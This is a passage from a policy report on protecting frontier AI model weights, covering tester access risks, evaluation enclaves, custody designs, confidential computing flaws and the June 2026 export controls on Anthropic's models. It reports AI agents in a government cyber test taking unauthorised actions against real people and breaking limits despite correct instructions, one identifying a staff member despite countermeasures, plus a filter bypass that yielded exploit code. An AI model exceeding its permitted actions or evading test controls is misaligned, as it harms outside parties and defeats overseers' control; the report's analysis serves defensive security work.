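| Credential compromise | Someone steals a tester's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
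| Access persistence | An account stays open after the test and someone uses it | Medium | Not rated | High |

The other rows cover the model's settings, training data and earlier test results, the tools connected to it and the computers that run it. Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk and that permission to change the model carries the most.

Testers at an institute may ask to read a model's internals, including the weights, to find out whether it is deliberately underperforming. The matrix rates the risk of theft in this case as high, because a dishonest tester, or a hacker using a tester's login, could copy the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend three kinds of control. The developer should provide a protected environment from which nobody can export data. Both sides should screen the testers, limit their access to what the test requires, and log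 and review each session. The contract should protect the developer's intellectual property and require the testers to destroy the data afterwards.

The protected environment matters most in this example because it can prevent the theft. Logs may reveal a theft in progress, but a contract is useful mainly for suing someone after the weights have been stolen. If the testers need only activations, the developer could also run the model and send them the activations, so nobody outside the company would have access to the weights.

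The framework's list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, even though the matrix rates that risk as high for anyone who can change the model. An obvious precaution would be to let testers fine-tune only a separate copy on the developer's servers and have the developer delete that copy afterwards. The lack of a rating for access persistence for people who can read the internals also seems hard to justify, because a spy could use a forgotten account that can still open the weights file.

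The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative. The study drew on 39 experts through three workshops in late 2025 and individual consultations. Google, which funded the study, develops some of the models that outsiders want to test. The framework does not look obviously slanted in Google's favour, since it recommends controlled access rather than blanket restrictions.

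A bigger limitation here is that the framework covers testing companies and independent researchers but explicitly excludes government regulators and law enforcement, so applying it to AISI or CAISI is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for the technical controls, since a stolen login is equally useful whoever it belonged to. It is weaker for the contracts, because a private tester can promise to report a dangerous discovery only to the developer, while informing the government is part of an institute's job. A lawsuit would also worry a small company much more than a government.

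### Keeping both sides' secrets

When the developer runs the testers' code on its own servers, it keeps its weights in-house, but the testers have to hand over their tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, criticise most proposals for secure testing for protecting the developer's secrets but neglecting the testers'. Under one such proposal, the developer would have to read and approve all of the testers' code.

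The developer might then train its next model on the test questions, perhaps by accident, and the model would score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of about half of 31 models. An institute also may not be allowed to show a company its questions about biological weapons, because they may contain dangerous or classified information.

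A secure enclave can protect both sides. This is a computer that uses confidential computing, so that even its owner cannot read the data it is working on. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator could use one:

1. One of them rents the enclave and starts it. The only special power this gives them is the ability to turn it off.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and checks that this is the software they agreed on.
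3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the code that scores the answers.
4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The fourth step is awkward because the code may also contain trade secrets. If the evaluator cannot read the developer's code, it cannot be sure that the code will not send the questions back to the developer. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code. The enclave then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding or multiplying numbers, none of which can send data out.

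In 2024 the British institute took part in an early trial with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents the trial as a case study in evaluating frontier models. Anthropic supplied the model, the institute supplied biology questions, and the test took under two hours. But Trask and colleagues report that the model was GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published in 2019, and that the test used five rows of data. The trial therefore showed that the procedure could work, but not that a frontier developer would trust it with a valuable model.

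In 2026 Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, into an enclave with a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, a non-profit research institute that studies AI auditing, tested the model on unused questions from a private safety benchmark. Singapore's national institute also tested it, using its own secret prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time an enclave had let one organisation run private tests on another's frontier-class model without either seeing the other's tests or weights. They describe the method in detail but publish no test scores.

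The evaluators still had to trust Google heavily. Google had not rewritten the model to use only open-source components, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Nobody outside Google could fully rebuild the enclave's software to check it, and Google's own service verified the fingerprint. An enclave is supposed to protect its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against them. Here the cloud company also owned the model, so the evaluators needed Google to help keep their questions hidden from Google itself. Most of the paper's contributors work for Google or OpenMined, though they disclose these weaknesses plainly.

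An independent cloud company would solve part of the problem. Model size is harder to handle, because the largest models are far too big for one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and would need many protected chips working together. Protection slows the computing by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took the most effort. An institute could reduce this work by agreeing on standard terms and reusable test software with each developer long before it needs them.

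An enclave also does not make a test more thorough. If the approved code only sends the model questions and records its answers, the testers still have black-box access, with better privacy. The same method could in principle let them study a model's internals without seeing its weights, which would be more valuable to an institute than keeping its questions secret.

### Making the test facility safe

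In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that, during one of its cyber tests in July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. The institute stopped the tests and found no evidence of real-world harm.

A test facility can therefore be dangerous even if it never holds any weights. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters, a common practice in such tests, so the facility had to provide its own protections. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and strengthened its security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

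It first tightened internet access, which it had allowed because real attackers have it. Cutting the connection completely would make tests safer but less realistic, and the institute might underestimate what a model can do. For many tests, a facility could provide copies of common software tools and imitations of popular websites on a closed network. If a test does need the internet, staff should have to justify it and limit the connection to the few addresses it requires.

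The second change was to monitor tests as they run. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring did not detect anything until 28 July. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixed, automatic controls for conditions that testers can define precisely, because checking a condition can be easier than solving the task. For example, a program can block every connection to an unapproved address without analysing the model's plans.

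The institute also changed how it designs tests. Some of the tasks had contained mistakes that made them seem impossible to solve by the permitted route, and the institute suspects this encouraged the models to look for other routes. Checking that every task has a legitimate solution takes little effort and should help, but it is not enough, because some models broke the limits even when they had correct instructions. Test designers should assume that a capable model may ignore the rules, and should decide in advance how much damage it could do.

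The episode also suggests that an institute would need to respond faster before it could hold weights. Once the alarm went off, the staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. That is respectable for a facility that reaches models through a developer's service, since the developer can also cut the connection. But an hour is long enough to copy even a very large model over a fast connection.

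## Holding weights in custody

As far as public sources show, no national AI safety institute holds the weights of a closed frontier model. Some of the technology an institute would need to act as custodian works in demonstrations. The effect of custody on the risk of theft would depend mostly on whether the institute's copy adds to the existing copies or replaces one.

### What is known

In their published accounts of working with AISI and CAISI, OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention handing over weights. No post listed on AISI's website by 26 October 2026 has a title or summary about custody. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it could not require them to deposit weights.

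A secret custody arrangement is possible, since CAISI's 2026 agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and a government could run a model on a classified machine without announcing it. Closed weights can go onto government hardware. In January 2025 OpenAI announced a plan to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos is a nuclear weapons laboratory with unusually strong security, but it wants to use the model for its own research, so it is a customer rather than a custodian of the weights.

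### Four designs

The word "custody" covers several arrangements with very different risks.

| Design | Who has weights that are ready to run | Does it add a copy? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow of a sealed copy | The developer | Yes, but an encrypted one | Investigating a theft, or keeping a model available if its developer fails |
| State-run test facility | The developer and, during tests, the state | Yes | Tests that the developer must not see |
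| Shared control | The developer, once the institute has supplied a second key | No | Stopping the model from running on unapproved machines |
| Sole repository | The custodian | No, if the developer deletes its own copies | A model too dangerous to circulate but worth keeping |

In escrow, the developer deposits an encrypted copy that nobody opens unless an agreed event happens, such as a theft or a bankruptcy. The disks can sit in a vault with no network connection, so this is the cheapest and safest way to hold a second copy, but it does nothing to protect the first. For some purposes the institute would not need the weights. To check that the model on sale is the one it tested, for example, it can keep a fingerprint, a 32-byte code that is calculated from the file and is useless to a thief.

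A state-run test facility needs a working copy of the model. Its testers could then ask classified questions without showing them to the company, and could alter the model as freely as someone who had stolen it could. They would also need expensive chips and engineers who understand each developer's software. The evaluation enclaves that Google and others have tried offer some of the same privacy with less exposure of the weights, so a government should have a specific reason for holding the weights itself.

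Under shared control, the weights stay encrypted on the developer's servers, and decrypting them requires both the developer's key and the institute's. An employee who stole the encrypted file could not run it elsewhere. But a model has to stay decrypted while it serves customers, so the second key would not stop an intruder from using the model where it is already running. The developer might also have an unprotected copy from before the scheme began. Inspectors could look for one but could never be certain that none existed. The scheme would also give the institute control over whether a commercial product runs. If the institute's key server broke down, the developer might be unable to restart its service.

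A sole repository is the only one of the four designs that takes the weights away from the developer. For this to work, the developer would have to delete its backups, the partly trained versions it saved, and any smaller models distilled from the dangerous one. Its staff would still know how to build another. In a report published after its study of weights, RAND notes that a company can gather its weights on secured servers but not its methods, which are spread through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Before creating a repository, a government should also say why it wants to keep the model. It might want to find software flaws before criminals do, which is a decent reason, but without a reason like that, deletion is safer.

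The best-known proposal for a body that holds powerful AI is the international "Frontier AI Collaborative" described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It would acquire or develop advanced systems and give its members access to them. Access could reward countries that agree to stricter rules, and the body could use its models to repair critical infrastructure. Ho and colleagues admit that this might be hard to do without spreading dangerous technology, and say that the body would need to tightly restrict the movement of its weights. It would also have to keep its models running for many users, so it could not rely on a sealed vault.

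### The second-copy problem

Suppose that each year a developer has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen, a custodian holding a copy has a 2% chance, and the two risks are independent. These numbers are invented. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or 6.9%. Although the custodian's risk is less than half the developer's, depositing a copy makes a theft more than a third more likely. Over five years, the deposit raises the chance of a theft from about 23% to about 30%.

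Custody breaks even if it makes the developer's own copy safer by enough to cancel out the extra risk. If p is the developer's original risk and q is the custodian's, the developer's new risk has to be no higher than

(p − q) / (1 − q),

which here is 0.03 / 0.98, or about 3.1%.

| Custodian's yearly risk | Chance of at least one theft if the developer's risk stays at 5% | Level to which the developer's risk must fall to break even |
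|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 0% |

A deposit seems unlikely to cut the developer's risk from 5% to 3.1% unless the institute demands better security in return. A regulator could demand the same without taking a copy.

Replacing a copy is more promising. Suppose the developer would otherwise send its weights to an outside testing company, where the risk of theft is 3%. With copies at both the developer and the testing company, the chance of at least one theft is 7.85%. If the custodian does the testing instead, the chance falls to 6.9%. If the custodian held the only copy, it would be 2%, provided the developer had deleted all its copies.

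The assumption of independence has a limited effect, because the total must lie between 5% and 7% whether or not it holds. The total would be 5% if a custodian's copy were stolen only in years when the developer's was stolen too, perhaps because both used the same faulty chip. It would be 7% if the two thefts never happened in the same year.

Pooling is a bigger worry, because if five developers deposit their models with one institute, thieves could take all five in a single break-in. The collection would also attract more determined thieves than any one model, so a 2% risk of theft with one deposit might well be higher with five. Separate buildings and keys would help, at some cost.

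Nobody has published an estimate of this risk for a real institute. The July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is some evidence about that institute's defences, although it did not involve weights. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but the agents did not break out of their test environment or attack the institute's other systems, and they used internet access that a vault would not need. AISI also reported that three months earlier, an agent in a sealed-off part of its research platform had worked out the organisation's name and identified a staff member despite countermeasures. These incidents suggest that an institute should not store weights on the same systems it uses to test models' hacking abilities, though they do not show that a thief could steal weights from a well-built vault.

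### One deposit, step by step

A custodian can cut its own risk to well below 2% if the weights it holds are useless without a key it does not fully control. Suppose a developer deposits an unreleased one-terabyte model with an institute. Their contract lets the institute open the deposit and test the model for three weeks if someone steals the original, so that ministers can learn what the stolen model can do.

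The developer first runs the file through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. Changing a single weight changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. When the disks arrive, the institute repeats the calculation and compares the results. A match proves that the file has not changed since the developer hashed it, but not that it contains the right model. To check that, both sides should run the same prompts through the deposited model and the developer's working model before they seal the deposit. The two models' output probabilities should agree to within rounding errors. The deposit also needs to include the architecture and the software that runs the model, or the institute may be unable to use the weights in an emergency.

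Next, the developer encrypts the file with a random 256-bit key before anything leaves its building. Someone who steals the disks without the key gets nothing useful, so the key needs better protection than the disks.

The two sides can avoid trusting anyone with the whole key by splitting it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published an elegant way to do this. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 5, and draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 5 with each step. After one, two and three steps the line's height is 12, 17 and 22. The developer gives one of these numbers to each of three holders. Any two of them can redraw the line and trace it back to 7, while one alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can start anywhere. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, so that a single share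 gives no hint of the key's size either.)

The holders might be the developer, the institute and a court. If each has an independent 5% chance of losing its share to a thief, the chance that a thief gets two or more shares is about 0.7%, and the thief would still need the disks. The key can also be rebuilt if one holder accidentally loses its share.

To open the deposit, the institute makes a written request that lists the reason, the testers, the tests and the date access ends. Any two shares are enough to open it, so the institute cannot act alone, and the developer cannot block the request if the court agrees. The contract should define what counts as theft, or the parties will argue about it during the emergency.

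The machine that will run the model then has to pass attestation, in which it produces cryptographic evidence that its hardware, software and weights are exactly those approved. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released a public standard for this in September 2026 called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains how it works. The protected program requests a challenge, a single-use random value, from a key broker. The machine's chips sign a statement that ties together the challenge, a fingerprint of the running program and a temporary key for sending secrets to it. The broker checks that the signatures are genuine, that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them and that the statement is fresh. It sends the decryption key only if everything matches, in a form that only this program can open.

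OPAQUE designed its standard for developers who place models on their customers' computers. The company says it "protects the model from the customer". The same exchange would work with an institute in the customer's place, and the broker could also require the institute's approval if control is to be shared.

During the three weeks, the system logs who used the model, what they asked and how much data came out. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so an altered entry will no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next. The developer and the court should receive copies throughout the tests, because an institute that held the only log could rewrite all of it. The log records only what passes through the system, so it would not show someone attaching a device to the memory.

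When custody ends, the institute returns or destroys the disks. Destroying the key shares is quicker than destroying the disks and has the same effect, since the encrypted file is useless without the shares. Neither method can prove that nobody made a copy earlier. A thief who copied the encrypted disks in the first week can keep the copy for years in the hope of getting the key.

### Confidential computing and its weak points

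Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them. On an ordinary server, an administrator could then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside an area of memory for a protected program, encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip, and blocks every other program, including the operating system, from accessing it. Running a large AI model this way also requires graphics chips with their own protected mode and an encrypted link to the processor.

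The manufacturer makes attestation possible by building a secret signing key into each processor. When the machine starts, the chip fingerprints the software it loads and signs the result. A remote broker can check that signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The scheme therefore depends on the signing keys staying secret, and attackers have extracted some of them.

In October 2025, researchers in the United States published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, using parts that cost less than $1,000, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They used patterns in that traffic to recover secrets, including, in some cases, the signing keys of fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like an approved one, and the broker would then send that computer the decryption key. Pogorelec identifies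 this as a sharp limit of OPAQUE's standard, since a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as one made by the chip.

An attacker needs physical access to the hardware to do this. That is reassuring when the attacker is a hacker in another country, but much less so in custody, where the machines are in the custodian's own building and the developer may be worried about the custodian. Locked racks sealed by both parties would help, as would having a developer representative present during tests.

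Other weaknesses can be exploited without tools. Programs can leak information through the time they take or the order in which they read memory, which security engineers call side channels. Attestation identifies software but does not show that it is safe, so the chips will certify an approved program even if it has a flaw that lets users read the weights. OPAQUE's standard lets a developer withdraw access later, but this only stops a machine from getting the key again and cannot recover weights that a compromised machine has already decrypted and passed on.

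The published version of the standard is still a preview. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. Outsiders can download only a demonstration, which runs in one ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 checks cover the protocol's logic but not the cryptographic verification of graphics chips. A developer would need to repeat the test on the actual machines before trusting them with a frontier model.

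Experts who took part in *AI Security Priorities* ranked improving confidential computing fourth in importance among all their proposals. They ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for holding weights eighth, though it would protect more directly against physical tampering. Neither proposal made the top six for value relative to effort.

### The British research programme

The British government is funding research on many of the same problems. In January 2026, *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) announced a joint research programme between the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, and asked companies and academics for information. The programme aims to protect models in the data centres where developers build and run them, and to make Britain "a trusted location" for that work. It does not propose a government vault, but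 a custodian could use results from all eight of its possible research areas.

| Research area | What it involves | What a custodian could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions | Controlled links between networks that trust each other to different degrees | Let questions in and answers out while the weights stay put |
| Trusted computing | Secure start-up, and attestation of everything from firmware to weights | Check a machine before releasing a key |
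| Digital rights management | Cryptographic limits on copying, and proof that a system runs the approved weights | Run a shared-control scheme |
| Confidential computing | Better resistance to side channels and stronger assurance | Test a model without exposing its weights to staff |
| Advanced cryptography | Ways to calculate while revealing less of the data | Rely less on the chip maker |
| Monitoring of connections between chips | Detection of theft inside an AI cluster | Notice copying within its own facility |
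| Observability | Records that cover the whole system | Keep a fuller log |
| Defence against adversarial machine learning | Limits on what a model's answers reveal about it | Make extraction through questions harder |

Digital rights management is the area closest to custody. The term comes from the film and music industries, which have spent decades trying to let customers play a file without being able to copy it. They have had little success, partly because anyone can record a song while it is playing. AI developers have an easier task because a customer can get an answer from a model without its weights leaving the machine they run on.

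Replies were due by 28 February. The government said it would use them to refine its research priorities and plan technical pilots, in which it would compare approaches in a controlled environment, and that it might publish a short summary. One reply is public, the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Response to Call for Information* (2026), which urges the government to look beyond defences around the edge of a network. The advice is sound, although the consortium is an industry group that exists to promote the alternative, confidential computing.

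Little else has appeared. By May 2026 the UK government had not updated the call's web page, and none of AISI's posts up to late October announces a result. Pilots may be going on in private, which would be unsurprising for work involving the National Cyber Security Centre. In public, British policy has moved towards standards for developers. In September the prime minister promised to work on principles for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) followed in October, and says that the institute wants to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort, not to impose requirements.

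### Nuclear material

Governments have more experience of guarding uranium and plutonium than of guarding weights. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check a plant's books with a simple balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and has 108 left, the balance is 100 + 40 − 30 − 108 = 2 kilograms. Some of that may be stuck in the pipes or come from weighing errors. The inspectors want to know whether it could be theft, and they pay particular attention to amounts near 8 kilograms, which the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

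A custodian that starts the year with one copy of a model, receives none, ships none and finishes with one has a balance of 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. The balance would still be zero if a thief had copied the file in June, and better measurement would not reveal the theft. A fingerprint can show that someone has swapped or damaged the file, but not that someone has copied it.

Nuclear inspectors also use seals and cameras, which suit weights much better. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container between visits, whatever is inside it. A custodian could seal its server racks, film its vault and measure all the data that leaves. But a warning would leave less time to act than it does with plutonium. Turning stolen plutonium into a weapon takes a while, so finding a broken seal a fortnight later may still be useful, whereas a thief with the right chips could have a copied model running the next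 day.

Ho and colleagues mention two nuclear bodies as possible templates for their collaborative. One is the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which holds low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal suppliers have cut them off. This guaranteed supply is meant to give countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs. A custodian of AI models could make a similar offer to countries that might otherwise train or steal their own. It would have an advantage over the fuel bank because it could supply answers without handing over the weights, whereas the fuel bank has to ship the uranium.

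The other is the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 but which was never created. It would have owned or managed the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, in part because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. A sole repository for AI would face the same objection from any country that was behind.

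### Smallpox

Smallpox is the clearest example of custody limited to one or two sites. After the disease disappeared in the wild, laboratories around the world still had samples. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, caught the virus and died. Under pressure from the World Health Organization (WHO), laboratories destroyed their stocks or gave them up, and by the mid-1980s only two authorised collections remained, one American and one Soviet. They are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia. WHO teams inspect both sites, and a committee reviews research that uses the live virus. No other laboratory may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genetic code. A similar rule could limit the share of a model's weights that others may hold, though a fifth of the weights might be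 more useful than a fifth of the genetic code.

The arrangement has kept the number of known holders of smallpox at two for about 40 years, but it has been less good at finding undeclared samples. In 2014 staff clearing a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s, and tests showed that two still contained live virus. A software company could mislay a file in many more places than a laboratory could mislay a vial.

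An authorised holder can also abuse its position. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox for use in war while it held one of the two collections.

Custody of smallpox has become less useful as biology has advanced. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. The smallpox genome is public, so a capable group might now be able to make smallpox without breaking into either repository. A repository for AI models would become less useful in the same way, and probably much sooner, as other groups trained comparable models. A government would also almost certainly have to compel or pay a developer to give up its weights, which may be the most valuable thing it owns, whereas the smallpox stocks that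 laboratories gave up had almost no commercial value.

### Software escrow

Companies have used escrow for software for decades. The supplier deposits a program's source code with an independent agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product, so that the program can still be maintained. Deposits are often incomplete or out of date, so agents offer to build the program from the deposit and check that it runs. An institute that holds a model's weights should likewise insist on checking that the model runs from the deposited files.

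The procedures of software escrow would transfer well to AI, but its purpose may not. Escrow exists to get the code to another party when something goes wrong, while an institute worried about proliferation wants to keep the weights where they are. Suppose a country's hospitals relied on a foreign model, and its government, remembering the American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users, negotiated a deposit that it could open if access stopped. This would be sensible protection for the hospitals, but a trade dispute could then put a frontier model's weights in the hands of another government, and perhaps of several at once if other countries had signed the same contract. The escrow agent could reduce that risk by running the model for the hospitals itself and releasing the weights to nobody, though it would then need a data centre as well as secure storage.

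## Deciding who may receive a powerful model

A model's developer usually decides who else may use it, whether through a copy of the weights or through a service. In June 2026 the American government intervened twice in these decisions. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to choose early recipients together with federal agencies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar every foreign national from two Anthropic models. CAISI and AISI had both tested the safeguards on those models, but neither had the power to decide who could use them.

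### How export control deals with diversion

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. An exporter must find out whether the item is on the control list, which country it is going to, who will receive it (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use). Some combinations of these answers require a licence, which BIS can refuse or grant with conditions, such as a ban on resale.

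The buyer may lie about any of this, so BIS publishes "red flags", or signs of possible diversion, which exporters should investigate before shipping. BIS can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on particular transactions. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

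The system was built for physical goods, and it fits AI models less well.

| | Machine tool | Copy of a model's weights | Use of a model through a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | The tool | The file | Disputed: the model, each answer, or nothing |
| Destination | The buyer's country | Wherever the receiving computer is | The user's location, which is easy to disguise |
| End user | A named buyer | The recipient, and anyone who gets a further copy | An account holder whom the provider may barely know |
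| Checking afterwards | Inspectors can visit the factory and find the tool | Inspectors cannot rule out further copies | The provider can read its logs and close the account |

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because officials track goods by serial number. This is a strong objection to relying on controls once a copy of the weights has left the developer. It is much weaker for a model that people use through a service, because the provider is a chokepoint. Anthropic, for example, switched off both of its models worldwide within hours.

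### The 2025 rule on weights

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would need a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. But companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries could receive them without an individual licence if they stored them under specified security conditions.

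By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. The 100-billion-weight model described earlier would take about a seventeenth of the threshold. The threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computation they have used, but it is an imperfect measure of danger. A model distilled from a frontier model might have many of the same skills and still fall well below the threshold.

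The rule also addressed two ways around the licence requirement. A foreign company could set up an American subsidiary, pay an American cloud provider to train a model for it, and then send the weights to its home country. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that BIS added a red flag so that cloud providers would look into such customers before handing over the weights. BIS also extended its control to some weights produced abroad, so that a company could not avoid the control by training elsewhere with American technology.

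Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Lawyers disagree about the effect of that announcement. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise describes 4E091 as currently unenforced.

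These accounts are compatible if Commerce announced the repeal but never completed it, since a press release cannot repeal a regulation. The safest description is that 4E091 had no practical effect in June 2026 but may still have been part of the regulations. This could matter because a government can revive an unenforced rule much faster than it can write a new one.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. To prevent misuse, Anthropic was therefore relying mainly on filters for Fable and on its choice of customers for Mythos.

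Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable's filters. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could receive either model.

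Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work.

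Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and less capable model.

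If that comparison is right, the order kept almost no dangerous ability from foreign attackers, who could get the same results from models that remained available. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. But the comparison comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a lot of money at stake. Officials may also have worried more about what else people might get out of Fable than about these vulnerabilities, since outsiders had found a way past its filters within three days of its release. Anthropic says nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

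On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, but officials could name everyone who would receive it, whereas Fable was for anyone with an account. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its next model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

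Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That wording is too vague for another developer to use as a standard.

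The shutdown also hurt people who were using the models for defence. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States lacks both a standard way to assess such risks and proportionate remedies. One such remedy might have been to switch off Fable's help with cybersecurity for a week while leaving the rest of the model available. Five senators warned in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that customers who cannot rely on American models may turn to Chinese ones.

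### What CAISI and AISI contributed

Anthropic says that the American government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before its release. The order's terms then also covered AISI's British staff, because they are foreign nationals.

CAISI's clearest contribution came during the negotiations. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to favour the company, since the old safeguards had led to the order, though safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious gap. The assessment also reached the public only through Anthropic, which had an incentive to quote the most flattering part, and CAISI could not easily correct the record. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026)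 reports that, days after the 2 June order, the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

No public account shows that Lutnick consulted CAISI before he signed the letter, even though it is part of his department. Officials had a report from Amazon, an objection from Anthropic and a few hours to decide. A quick comparison with other models would have helped them more than almost anything else, and CAISI had the staff and access to attempt one.

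### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Sending a copy of a model's weights abroad is probably an export. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export-control law because they are the technology itself. In June, the Commerce Department treated foreign users' access as an export even though the weights stayed on the servers and the users received only answers. Mayer Brown calls this approach novel.

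The order relied partly on the idea of a "deemed export". If someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. This rule could plausibly apply to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights. It is much harder to apply to a Canadian customer who asks Fable to check a contract and never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

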